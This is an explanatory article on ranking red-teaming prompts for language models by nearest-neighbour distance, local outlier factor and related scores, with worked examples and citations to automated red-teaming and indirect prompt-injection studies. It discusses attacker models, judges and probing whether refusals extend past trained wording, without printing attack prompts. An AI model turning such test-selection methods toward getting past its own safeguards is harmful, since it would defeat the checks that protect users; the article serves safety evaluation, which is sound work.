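# Finding rare and novel red-teaming test cases with k-nearest-neighbour density in embedding space

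## Red-teaming, embeddings and nearest neighbours

Red-teaming is the practice of probing an AI system for inputs that make it behave harmfully or wrongly. A test case is one prompt or attack to run against the system, and the candidate pool is the set of test cases from which a red team chooses. Pools can hold tens of thousands of prompts, sometimes millions, which is far more than a team can run or read. One way to choose is to turn every prompt into a vector (a list of numbers that locates a point in space), measure how far each point is from its k nearest neighbours, where k is a whole number the tester sets, and test the most isolated prompts first. Crowded regions contain the common kinds of prompt. A point far from all the others represents an unusual prompt, and testers hope it will expose a failure that common prompts would not.

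### Where test cases come from

Red-teaming varies a good deal in scale and method. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some engagements lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some used a fixed number of queries, while others ran until the results converged.

People can produce very large pools of test cases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against AI agents. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for 67,634 verdicts. They had in effect done a first round of selection themselves, since about three in four attempts never reached a judge. The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks.

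Language models write test cases too. Usually, an attacker model generates a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge (often another model) decides whether the response counts as a failure. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA follow this arrangement in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, and use the judge's verdicts as the reward for training a small attacker. They prepared 36,220 instructions for training and another 29,400 for testing the attacker on goals absent from the training. Each instruction asks for an attack, so producing this many attacks takes little human labour. The team still considers human red-teaming highly desirable because people concentrate on inputs that real users are likely to send, although automated methods cover more situations and find examples that people miss.

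Logs of ordinary use supply prompts that nobody wrote as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a model that was not yet released generate the next reply. Researchers outside the company can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Its open release contains 3.2 million queries, according to *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots.

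### Why a team must choose

Every test case requires at least one response from the target and one verdict on that response. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) considers the resulting problem of choosing which attack to try next from a fixed library, given a limited number of attempts and taking total cost into account.

Judging responses can use up a budget on its own. Huang and colleagues found the cost of running a frontier model as judge over all of WildChat "prohibitively high even for a single design requirement", and used weaker, cheaper models as filters before it. One practitioner in the interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also called large-scale evaluation with high-quality models resource-intensive, and warned that judges need testing before anyone relies on them. Human verdicts cost even more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in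 the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 when a person did it and about $0.001 when a language model did. At those rates, a million verdicts would cost $83,000 or about $1,000, and a chatbot's reply is usually much longer than a TikTok comment. Where people have to read the results, *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) favours a small, varied set of responses over a large, redundant one, and the same reasoning applies to prompts.

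Embedding prompts is cheap by comparison. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared language models and embedding models on the same 37 language tasks. The best language model cost $154 per pass through the tasks, while an embedding model of nearly equal quality cost $0.11. Even the cheapest language model cost about $3. These figures don't measure the cost of red-teaming directly, but the gap is wide enough that a team can embed the entire pool and run the target and the judge on only a selection.

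### What a random sample misses

The obvious way to cut a pool down is to draw from it at random. If a kind of prompt makes up a share p of a large pool, the chance that n random draws include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 prompts is of a given kind, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one example is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 30,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, noting that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The same formula gives a chance of about 10%.

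Meanwhile, the common kinds appear many times in the sample. WildChat contains large families of near-identical automated prompts. Repetition can survive even careful filtering. *EUDAIMONIA* still had 1,047 candidate queries after filtering, and merging duplicates and removing near-duplicates cut them to 368. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) deals with WildChat's families by grouping prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each group. This works on templates with a fixed opening but misses prompts that make the same request in different words. To detect those, a team needs a measure of similarity in meaning.

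Random sampling preserves proportions, so a team that wants to know how often something goes wrong should use it rather than a selection of isolated prompts. In the study by Williams and colleagues, replies to a uniform sample of traffic correctly predicted whether a category of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by at least half. For the same categories, predictions based on prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour were correct 54% of the time. Selecting isolated prompts helps to find kinds of prompt that a small random sample would probably leave out.

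### From a prompt to a vector

An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get nearby vectors. The model that does this is an encoder. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, set out the steps for Google's current encoder, and most others differ only in detail:

1. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
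2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, computes one vector for each token. Every token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides of it, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.
3. The encoder averages the token vectors into a single vector. This step is known as mean pooling.
4. A final linear map brings the result to a standard size, here 3,072 numbers, whatever the length of the text.

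For the distances to be meaningful, the model must also be trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The training loss falls as the vectors of a matching pair come to point in the same direction, and rises when a text's vector points the same way as those of unrelated texts in the batch. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured the effect of this training in an older system, *Sentence-BERT*. When they only averaged the outputs of BERT, a language model from 2018, the similarity between vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings across seven tests of sentence similarity. After training on sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.75.

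Sentence-BERT shows why one vector per text became the standard. The original BERT had to process two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took 49,995,000 runs and about 65 hours. Computing a separate vector for each of the 10,000 sentences took about five seconds.

An encoder's training pairs determine which texts it treats as similar. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, points out that an encoder trained to put paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its answer. Encoders also discard text beyond their maximum input length, so two long prompts that differ only near the end may receive identical vectors. Unfamiliar subjects cause more trouble in a search for rare prompts. When Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoder on arguments about topics it had trained on, its rank correlation with human ratings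 was 0.74, but on a topic held out of training it was 0.51. BERT, which processed both arguments together, dropped less, to 0.57. An encoder may therefore place a prompt least reliably when the prompt is least like its training data, and some prompts will look isolated because the encoder misplaced them.

### Two distances, one order

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three coordinates to thousands. For vectors x and y with coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ,

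d(x, y) = √ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals the dot product x·y (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) divided by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The two measures can disagree when lengths differ. Take the point (1, 0) and ask which of (3, 0) and (0, 1) is closer. By cosine it is (3, 0), which points in exactly the same direction. By Euclidean distance it is (0, 1), at 1.41 against 2. The disagreement disappears once every vector has length 1, and dividing a vector by its own length is enough to achieve that. Expanding the square gives

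d² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y = 1 + 1 − 2 x·y = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

because on unit vectors the dot product is the cosine. As the cosine rises from −1 to 1, the distance falls steadily from 2 to 0, so sorting by highest cosine and sorting by smallest distance produce the same list. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) states this as a theorem, with the corollary that both measures return the same k nearest neighbours. The formula also converts thresholds. Huang and colleagues treated queries with a cosine above 0.85 as near-duplicates, which on unit vectors means a distance below √0.3, or about 0.55.

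Many encoders already scale their vectors to length 1. OpenAI's do so by default, according to the company's *Embeddings FAQ*, and the encoders in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) also scale their output before comparison. If an encoder doesn't, the tester should scale the vectors. An encoder that learned from cosine similarity, as Google's did, received no training signal about length, so there is little reason to let length affect a distance.

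Cosine and Euclidean distance rank a prompt's neighbours in the same order when vectors have unit length, but their averages can rank prompts differently. Suppose prompt A has two neighbours at cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) of 0.02 and 0.18, and prompt B has two at 0.09. A is more isolated on average, at 0.10 against 0.09. The Euclidean distances are 0.20 and 0.60 for A and 0.42 for both of B's neighbours, which makes B more isolated, at 0.42 against 0.40. A team that scores prompts by their mean neighbour distance should choose one measure and report which it used. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) notes that vectors with many dimensions cause the same problems for cosine as for Euclidean distance, although many people believe cosine suits such data better.

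### Finding the neighbours

Nearest-neighbour search finds the k points in a set that are closest to a given point. Exact search computes the distance to every point and keeps the k smallest. Baidya puts its practical limit at a few tens of thousands of documents for systems that must answer a user at once, but a red team scores its pool only occasionally and can wait longer. Reimers and Gurevych needed about 0.01 seconds to compare 10,000 vectors with one another. The work grows with the square of the pool size, so a million vectors would take a couple of minutes at that rate, and several times longer with today's longer vectors. For larger pools, approximate search examines only a promising part of the set. One family of methods (HNSW) links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. Another (IVF) sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the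 nearest ones. FAISS, a free library from Meta, implements both. Approximate search occasionally misses a neighbour, which hardly matters for most uses. Here, though, it makes a prompt look more isolated than it is, because a more distant neighbour takes the place of the missed one. Recomputing exact distances for the prompts at the top of the ranking corrects this and takes little computation.

### The procedure in five steps

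1. **Embed.** Run every prompt in the candidate pool through one encoder and scale the vectors to length 1. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable.
2. **Choose a reference set.** This is the set of texts to which the team will measure distances: the pool itself, past tests, or user traffic. The choice determines what "isolated" means. The same encoder must embed these texts as well.
3. **Compute neighbour distances.** For each prompt, find its k nearest neighbours in the reference set and record either the distance to the k-th of them or the mean distance to all k. If the reference set is the pool, leave the prompt itself out, or its nearest neighbour will always be itself at distance zero.
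4. **Rank.** Sort the prompts by this score, most isolated first.
5. **Cut.** Take prompts from the top until the budget runs out, or take every prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. With 50,000 prompts and money for 500 runs, the cut falls at the top 1%.

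## How neighbour distances measure density and isolation

Besides the k-th neighbour distance and the mean distance to all k neighbours, a tester can use a score that takes into account how crowded the neighbours themselves are. The choice of score can put different prompts at the top of the list, as ten points on a line show:

−0.1, 1, 2, 3, 6.2, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 11.0

Each point represents a prompt, and the reference set is the pool itself. The four points from −0.1 to 3 form a loose group, like prompts that share a broad topic but little wording. The four from 10.0 to 10.3 form a crowded family, like prompts made from one template. The point 6.2 belongs to neither, and 11.0 lies just outside the crowded family. All neighbour scores below use k = 2.

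### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The k-th neighbour distance, r_k, is the distance from a prompt to the k-th closest other prompt in the reference set. The closest point to 6.2 is 3, at a distance of 3.2, and the second closest is 10.0, at 3.8, so its r_2 is 3.8, the highest of the ten points. The point −0.1 has the next highest, at 2.1. The point 11.0 has an r_2 of only 0.8 and ranks sixth, behind every member of the loose group.

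*Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, 2000) proposed ranking points by r_k and taking the top n. This improved on a method by Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng, in which the user chose a distance and the program flagged every point with too few others inside it. Ramaswamy and colleagues objected that a suitable distance is hard to know in advance, and that the method did not rank the flagged points, although a point with hardly any neighbours is a stronger outlier than one with several. With a ranking, the user only has to decide how many points to take, and a red team's budget usually sets that number.

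A ranking can also save computation. As a program scans the reference set for a prompt's neighbours, the k-th smallest distance found so far never rises. Once that distance drops below the lowest score in the current top n, the program can stop scanning because the prompt cannot be selected. The program rules out members of a crowded family early because it soon finds k close neighbours for each. A team choosing 500 prompts from 50,000 can get the exact top 500 this way without completing the scan for most of the others.

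### Mean distance to k neighbours

Because r_k is the distance to a single neighbour, it ignores how close the other k − 1 are. Suppose nine of prompt A's neighbours are at a distance of 0.1 and the tenth is at 0.5, while all ten of prompt B's neighbours are at 0.5. Both prompts have an r_10 of 0.5, although A has nine near-copies and B has none. Angiulli and Pizzuti (2002), in *Fast Outlier Detection in High Dimensional Spaces*, raised this objection to r_k and proposed adding up the distances to all k neighbours instead. Dividing the sum by k gives the mean neighbour distance:

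m_k(x) = (1/k) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)

where d₁ is the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, d₂ the distance to the next, and so on. The mean is 0.14 for A and 0.50 for B. As long as k is the same for every prompt, the sum and the mean produce the same ranking.

On the ten points, m_2 gives the same order as r_2, with 6.2 first at 3.5 and −0.1 second at 1.6. The two scores can rank prompts differently when one has a near-duplicate. For example, if one prompt has its two nearest neighbours at 0.05 and 0.90 and another has both at 0.60, the first is more isolated by r_2 (0.90 against 0.60) but less isolated by m_2 (0.475 against 0.60). r_2 suits a team that wants to find an unusual prompt even when the pool contains two versions of it. m_2 is better if the team regards the second version as wasted effort, although removing near-duplicates before scoring is a more direct solution.

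Software packages differ in how they compute these scores. *Class KNNWeightOutlier*, written by the developers of the open-source data-mining library ELKI, explains that their program reports the sum of the k distances, whereas others may report the average. It also notes that some methods count a point as its own neighbour. This second difference matters more, because with k = 2 a program that counts the point itself will return the distance to the nearest other prompt instead of the second nearest. The ten points can be used to check a program, which should give 6.2 a score of 3.8. A score of 3.2 means the program has counted the point itself.

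### From distance to density

In statistics, density is the amount of probability per unit of volume. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, showed how to estimate it from neighbour distances. Draw a ball around x that is just large enough to reach the k-th neighbour. The ball contains k of the n reference points, or a share k/n. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives the estimate:

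density(x) ≈ k / (n × V(r_k))

A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V(r) = c_d × r^d, where the constant c_d depends only on d. The ball is an interval of length 2r on a line and a disc of area πr² in a plane.

For the ten points, n is 9 because each point is compared with the other nine. The density at 6.2 is 2 / (9 × 7.6), or about 0.03. At 10.1, where r_2 is 0.1, it is 2 / (9 × 0.2), or about 1.11. A density can exceed 1 because it is the share of points per unit of length, and the crowded family takes up much less than one unit.

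The probability inside the ball averages exactly k/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution. In a report version of their paper, Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry put that fraction in the formula where later authors write k/n. They prove that the estimate converges on the true density as the reference set grows, provided that k also grows, but more slowly than n.

A team that only wants to rank prompts does not need to calculate the volume. When k, n and d are the same for every prompt, r_k is the only quantity in the formula that varies, and a larger r_k means a larger volume and therefore a lower density. Sorting prompts from the largest r_k to the smallest thus gives the same list as sorting them from the lowest density to the highest. It also avoids raising distances to the power of several thousand, which ordinary computer arithmetic handles badly.

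The equivalence no longer holds when prompts have different reference sets. Suppose a red team uses k = 10 to measure some prompts against 10,000 past tests and others against a million user messages. An r_10 of 0.5 then means ten neighbours out of 10,000 for a prompt in the first group and ten out of a million for one in the second, so the second prompt lies in a region with a hundredth of the density. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, where they ordered test inputs for neural networks that classify images and texts. They measured each input against the training examples of one class at a time, and some classes had many more examples than others. They therefore made k a fixed fraction of the class size, which keeps k/n constant and lets r_k be compared across classes. With a fraction of one in a thousand, the red team would use k = 10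 for the past tests and k = 1,000 for the user messages.

A small difference in distance can mean a large difference in density. If one prompt's r_k is twice another's, its density is lower by a factor of 2^d, which is 2 on a line, 4 in a plane and 1,024 in ten dimensions. The mean neighbour distance has no such conversion. *DR-SNE* (Kazanskii, 2026) uses its inverse to measure how tightly packed the points around a given point are, but does not present this as an estimate of probability density. A red team can rank prompts by either distance, but a prompt with twice the distance is not necessarily half as common.

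### Comparing a prompt with its neighbours

All the scores so far apply one standard to the whole pool, which is why 11.0 ranks so low. It is 0.7 away from a family whose members are 0.1 apart, but a gap of 0.7 would be unusually small in the loose group. Any cut-off on r_2 low enough to include 11.0 also includes all four members of the loose group.

In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) illustrated the problem with a loose cluster of 400 points in a plane, a dense cluster of 100, and two outliers, one of them close to the dense cluster. They showed that if points in the loose cluster are further from their nearest neighbours than this outlier is from the dense cluster, no setting of Knorr and Ng's method can flag the outlier without also flagging some of those points. They therefore proposed comparing the density around each point with the density around its neighbours.

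A simple version of the idea needs only r_k. Divide a point's r_k by the average r_k of its k nearest neighbours:

ratio(x) = r_k(x) / (average r_k of x's neighbours)

The neighbours of 11.0 are 10.3 and 10.2. Their r_2 values, 0.2 and 0.1, average 0.15, so the ratio for 11.0 is 0.8 / 0.15, or 5.3. The neighbours of 6.2 are 3 and 10.0. Their r_2 values, 2.0 and 0.2, average 1.1, so the ratio for 6.2 is 3.8 / 1.1, or 3.5. The ratio ranks 11.0 first and 6.2 second. The ratio for −0.1 is only 2.0 because its neighbours are also fairly far from their own neighbours.

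### The local outlier factor

The ratio is a simplification of the score that Breunig and colleagues defined, the local outlier factor (LOF). The full calculation has four steps:

1. **Neighbour distances.** Find r_k and the k nearest neighbours of every point.
2. **Reachability distances.** For a point p and its neighbour o, take the larger of two numbers: the distance between them, and o's own k-th neighbour distance. In symbols, reach(p, o) = max{r_k(o), d(p, o)}.
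3. **Local reachability density.** Average p's reachability distances to its k neighbours and take the inverse: lrd(p) = 1 / (average reach(p, o)).
4. **Comparison.** Divide each neighbour's local reachability density by p's, and average the results: LOF(p) = average of lrd(o) / lrd(p).

A factor near 1 means that a point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher factor means that it is less crowded than they are.

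For 11.0, the reachability distances are 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.75. Both neighbours have an average of 0.15, so the factor is 0.75 / 0.15, or 5.0, close to the simple ratio. For 6.2, the reachability distances are 3.2 and 3.8, which average 3.5. Its neighbours, 3 and 10.0, have averages of 1.5 and 0.15. Dividing 3.5 by each gives 2.3 and 23.3, and the factor is their average, 12.8.

The full LOF therefore ranks 6.2 first and 11.0 second, the reverse of the simple ratio. The rankings differ because the simple ratio averages the neighbours' distances before dividing, which gives the most influence to the neighbour with the most space around it, 3. The LOF divides before averaging, so the most crowded neighbour, 10.0, has the most influence. The order of these steps makes little difference when a point's neighbours are all about equally crowded, but it matters for 6.2, which has one neighbour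 in each group.

Breunig and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the LOF that depend only on the largest and smallest reachability distances of the point and of its neighbours. For the point at 11.0, whose neighbours belong to one family, the bounds are 3.5 and 8. For the point at 6.2, they are 1.6 and 38. A refined version of the theorem, which treats the neighbours from each cluster separately, narrows the range for 6.2 to between 9.6 and 19. When a prompt lies between groups, a high LOF is a reliable sign that the prompt is unusual, but the exact value is not very informative.

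The table gives the scores of all ten points. The scores in its last two columns are based on random splits and distance from the centroid, not on neighbours.

| Point | r_2 | Mean distance | Simple ratio | LOF | Expected random splits | Distance from centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 2.78 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.02 | 3.88 | 4.37 |
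| 3 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 3.53 | 3.37 |
| 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.50 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 3.63 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 5.11 | 3.83 |
| 10.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.53 | 3.93 |
| 11.0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.84 | 4.63 |

The LOF separates ordinary points from unusual ones far more clearly than the simple ratio does. Every point except 6.2 and 11.0 has an LOF between 0.97 and 1.03, whereas the simple ratios of the same eight points range from 0.6 to 2.0. The point 10.0 looks twice as isolated as its neighbours by the simple ratio only because it is at the edge of its family.

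Much of this improvement comes from reachability distance, which evens out the scores inside a group by replacing small and somewhat accidental distances with the neighbour's own r_k. *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates* (Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel, 2014) describes a variant, Simplified-LOF, that uses ordinary distances instead but is otherwise the same. On the ten points, it still gives the point at 6.2 a score of 12.8 and raises the score of the point at 11.0 only from 5.0 to 6.25, but the other eight scores spread out to between 0.8 and 1.6. ELKI's documentation for *Class SimplifiedLOF* also describes its results on ordinary points as less stable. A team that tests only the very top of the list may not notice the difference, but one that works further down will start to pick prompts whose only unusual feature is being at the edge of a family.

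Schubert and colleagues also criticise the LOF itself. Its "density" is the inverse of a distance, with no volume term, and does not add up to 1 over the whole space as a density usually must. A factor of 5 therefore means that a prompt's neighbours are about five times as far away as is normal in its surroundings, not that the prompt is five times as rare. The LOF also has no fixed value at which a point becomes an outlier. In tests by Breunig and colleagues, the most unusual player in a set of ice hockey statistics had a factor of 2.4, while outliers among television images, each described by 64 numbers, reached 7. Schubert and colleagues instead estimate the density at a point and at each of its neighbours, and compute how many standard deviations the point falls below the neighbours' average.

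### Copies and very tight families

Exact copies can cause division by zero in relative scores. If a prompt has at least k copies, its k nearest neighbours are all at distance zero, so its r_k is zero. The denominator of the simple ratio is then zero for any prompt whose neighbours are all such copies. The local reachability density can become infinite for the same reason. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions, but a red team can delete the copies before scoring, since it has no reason to run the same prompt twice.

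Near-copies are a harder problem because their LOF scores look valid. Suppose a template has thousands of versions, each about 0.001 from its nearest neighbours, and one version with an extra word is 0.02 from the rest. That version is about twenty times as far from its neighbours as they are from one another, so its LOF is about 20, higher than that of any of the ten points. Yet a distance of 0.02 probably reflects a trivial change. Pools drawn from WildChat are likely to contain many such cases because it has large families of automated prompts. Merging near-duplicates first removes most of them. A team can also require a minimum r_k before it considers a prompt's relative score.

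Relative scores require an extra step when the reference set is not the pool. To score a new prompt against past tests, the team also needs the r_k of each past test that is one of the prompt's neighbours, measured among the other past tests. It can compute and store these values once, then update them as it adds tests.

### Random splits and distance from the centroid

An isolation forest is a popular method of finding outliers that doesn't use distances. It picks a random coordinate and a random value between the lowest and highest in that coordinate, then splits the points at that value. It splits each part in the same way until every point is alone, and these splits form a tree. After building many trees, it averages the number of splits needed to isolate each point, which tends to be lower for unusual points.

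Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for the expected number of splits needed to isolate a point when the points lie on a line. For the ten points, the three lowest values are almost equal: 2.78 for −0.1, 2.83 for 6.2 and 2.84 for 11.0. The point −0.1 comes first, even though 6.2 has much more empty space around it, because a point at the end of the line needs a split on only one side, while a point in the middle needs one on each side. Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive than neighbour distances to unusual points in the middle of the data. For a single outlier between two groups, the gap required for the forest to detect it grows with the square root of the number of ordinary points. For the mean neighbour distance, the required gap depends instead on k and on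 how unevenly the ordinary points are spaced. The forest has the advantage of not requiring a choice of k.

The formula does not hold even in two dimensions, so these results are only a guide to how a forest behaves on embeddings. Another reason for caution is that a forest splits along one coordinate at a time, and a single coordinate of an embedding usually has no clear meaning. Rotating all the vectors together would leave every distance between prompts unchanged but could change the forest's scores.

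Distance from the centroid, the average of all the points, is the simplest score to compute and differs the most from neighbour distance. The centroid of the ten points is 6.37. The closest point to it is 6.2, which ranks last by distance from the centroid but first by r_2, mean distance and LOF. Similarly, in a pool with two large topics, the centroid may fall in an otherwise empty region between them. A prompt in that region would rank as the most typical in the pool by this score, although it resembles neither topic.

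### Which score suits which search

Suppose a team can run five of the ten prompts. If it picks the five with the largest r_2, it takes 6.2 and the whole loose group, and none from the crowded family or its edge. This is sensible if the loose group covers a subject the team has barely tested. Its members may be ordinary questions on that subject, but each is far from any other prompt, so the result of one test does little to predict the next. The r_k score, or the mean distance, is also the natural choice when the reference set consists of past tests and the team wants the candidates furthest from anything it has tried.

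The same selection can waste the budget if the topic is spread out only because people phrase it in many ways. Creative writing requests, for example, may be scattered across the embedding space without posing any unusual risk. Ranking by an absolute score will keep selecting them, whereas a relative score will exclude most of them because their neighbours are just as far apart.

A relative score is more useful when the team already knows a crowded attack family well. If the developers have trained the target to refuse the family's usual wording, hundreds more examples from the middle of the family will probably produce the same refusal. A variant at the edge, like 11.0, is a better test of whether the refusal extends beyond the wording used in training. Ranking by r_2 would place that variant behind every member of the loose group, while LOF ranks it second.

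A team with both aims can rank the pool twice and divide its budget between the two lists. The lists will overlap at prompts like 6.2, which are far from everything and also far by the standards of their neighbours. The team can run those once and use the freed places for the next prompts on each list. Adding the two scores works less well, because r_k is a distance and the LOF is a ratio with no upper limit, so a few very high LOF values can dominate the ranking.

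## Rare, novel and diverse are different properties

For the ten points on a line, the reference set was the candidate pool itself. The same formulas work with any other reference set, but the scores then measure something else. Distance to the pool measures how rare a prompt is among the candidates. Distance to past tests measures how novel it is, or how little it resembles what the team has already run. Distance to user traffic measures how unusual it would be in deployment. Each of these scores describes a single prompt, but diversity is a property of a set, so a team can pick ten very isolated prompts and still end up with little variety.

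### Three reference sets

Three of the ten points, 2, 6.2 and 10.1, show how much the choice of reference set matters. Suppose the team has already run twelve tests. Ten are rewordings of 6.2, spaced 0.02 apart from 6.11 to 6.29, and two belong to the crowded family, at 10.05 and 10.15. Suppose also that a sample of user traffic contains 40 messages, spaced 0.1 apart from 0.05 to 3.95, so users write only about the topic of the loose group. With k = 2, the k-th neighbour distances are:

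| Prompt | To the pool (rarity) | To past tests (novelty) | To user traffic (unusualness in deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.13 | 0.05 |
| 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.01 | 2.35 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.25 |

Each column puts a different prompt first. (The reference sets differ in size, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.)

Prompt 6.2 is rare, but the team has already tested it ten times. Ranking by distance to the pool will put it first in every new round because the calculation doesn't include past tests. Users send messages like prompt 2 all the time, but the team has never tested one. Prompt 2 ranks only fifth among the ten points by distance to the pool, and it scores lowest of the three prompts against user traffic. Only its distance to past tests shows that it is untested. Prompt 10.1 could come from a template that an attacker model used repeatedly. It is common in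 the pool and the team has tested its family, but no ordinary user writes anything like it.

Statisticians make a similar distinction. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* uses "outlier detection" for finding unusual points within a data set and "novelty detection" for comparing new points with a clean reference set. Outlier detection methods look for points in sparse regions, so the outliers cannot form a dense cluster. In novelty detection, new points can form a dense cluster and still count as novel, as long as the reference set has few points in that region. A thousand versions of a new attack template would therefore be common in the pool and novel compared with past tests. scikit-learn's local outlier factor has a separate setting for novelty detection that gives wrong results for points in the reference set, so a team that uses it should score only new candidates.

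A sample of user traffic may also leave out some kinds of use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. A routine question about an attached contract might look unusual against that sample only because similar conversations are missing.

### Common in use but under-tested

Prompts like 2 are a practical concern. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the users testers had in mind and the people who use the system. Standard benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few jurisdictions, and the harms they miss are concentrated in other languages and in non-Western settings. The paper treats this gap as separate from diversity, since a set of English prompts can be highly varied and still contain nothing like what most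 users in another country write.

Standard tests also differ from ordinary use in English. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. With neural embeddings, the average similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts but only 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Kaur argues that a benchmark run without failures therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. In the extreme case, all the failures lie in a region that contains nearly all user queries but almost no benchmark prompts. The comparison covers only ordinary queries, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle the question.

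A team can search for common but under-tested prompts by dividing one mean neighbour distance by another:

ratio(x) = (mean distance from x to its k nearest tests) / (mean distance from x to its k nearest messages in the deployment pool)

The deployment pool is a sample of what the system receives in use. The ratio is high when users send many similar messages and the nearest tests are far away. With k = 2, the ratio is 4.12 / 0.05, or about 82, for prompt 2. It is 0.01 / 2.30, or about 0.004, for 6.2 and 0.05 / 6.20, or about 0.008, for 10.1.

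If the team uses k-th neighbour distances instead of means, the ratio has an exact link to density. Applying the density formula to both sets and dividing gives

density in deployment / density of tests ≈ (n_tests / n_deployment) × (r_tests / r_deployment)^d

where r_tests and r_deployment are the prompt's k-th neighbour distances to the two sets. The first factor is the same for every prompt, so sorting by the ratio of distances also sorts by the ratio of densities.

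The ratio does not help find rare prompts. A prompt at 100, far from every test and every user message, would score only 89.9 / 96.1 = 0.94. Teams looking for such prompts still need an isolation score. As with the relative scores, exact copies can make the ratio's denominator zero.

Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, set out this ratio to estimate how accurately a model recognises the setting of a sound recording when people have labelled only a few recordings. They weighted each labelled recording by its ratio, so that one representing many unlabelled recordings counted for more. In their tests on 1,620 recordings, the weighted estimate was close to the true accuracy when the labelled recordings were the central members of clusters. When they chose recordings to label that were as far apart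 as possible, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and the weights corrected only part of the error. When they chose the recordings about which the model was least certain, the weights did not help. A red team could weight its results the same way to estimate a failure rate from a selection of unusual prompts, but these mixed findings suggest a separate random sample is safer.

### When isolated prompts resemble one another

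Suppose we add four new prompts to the pool of ten points, at 30.0, 30.1, 30.2 and 30.3. With k = 4, each has three close neighbours, but its score is the distance to the fourth, at 11.0, which is about 19. The next highest score in the pool is 6.3, for the point at −0.1. The new prompts therefore take the top four places, although testing the first probably reveals most of what testing the other three would.

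Ranking by distance to past tests makes the problem worse, because the score doesn't depend on the other candidates. A thousand near-identical versions of a new attack template can all rank near the top.

Kaur gives a standard correction that shows how much of the budget such repetition wastes. If n prompts come in families of m, and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the prompts are worth roughly this many independent tests:

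n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 500 prompts come in families of 25, they are equivalent to about 147 independent tests when the correlation within each family is 0.1, and about 38 when it is 0.5.

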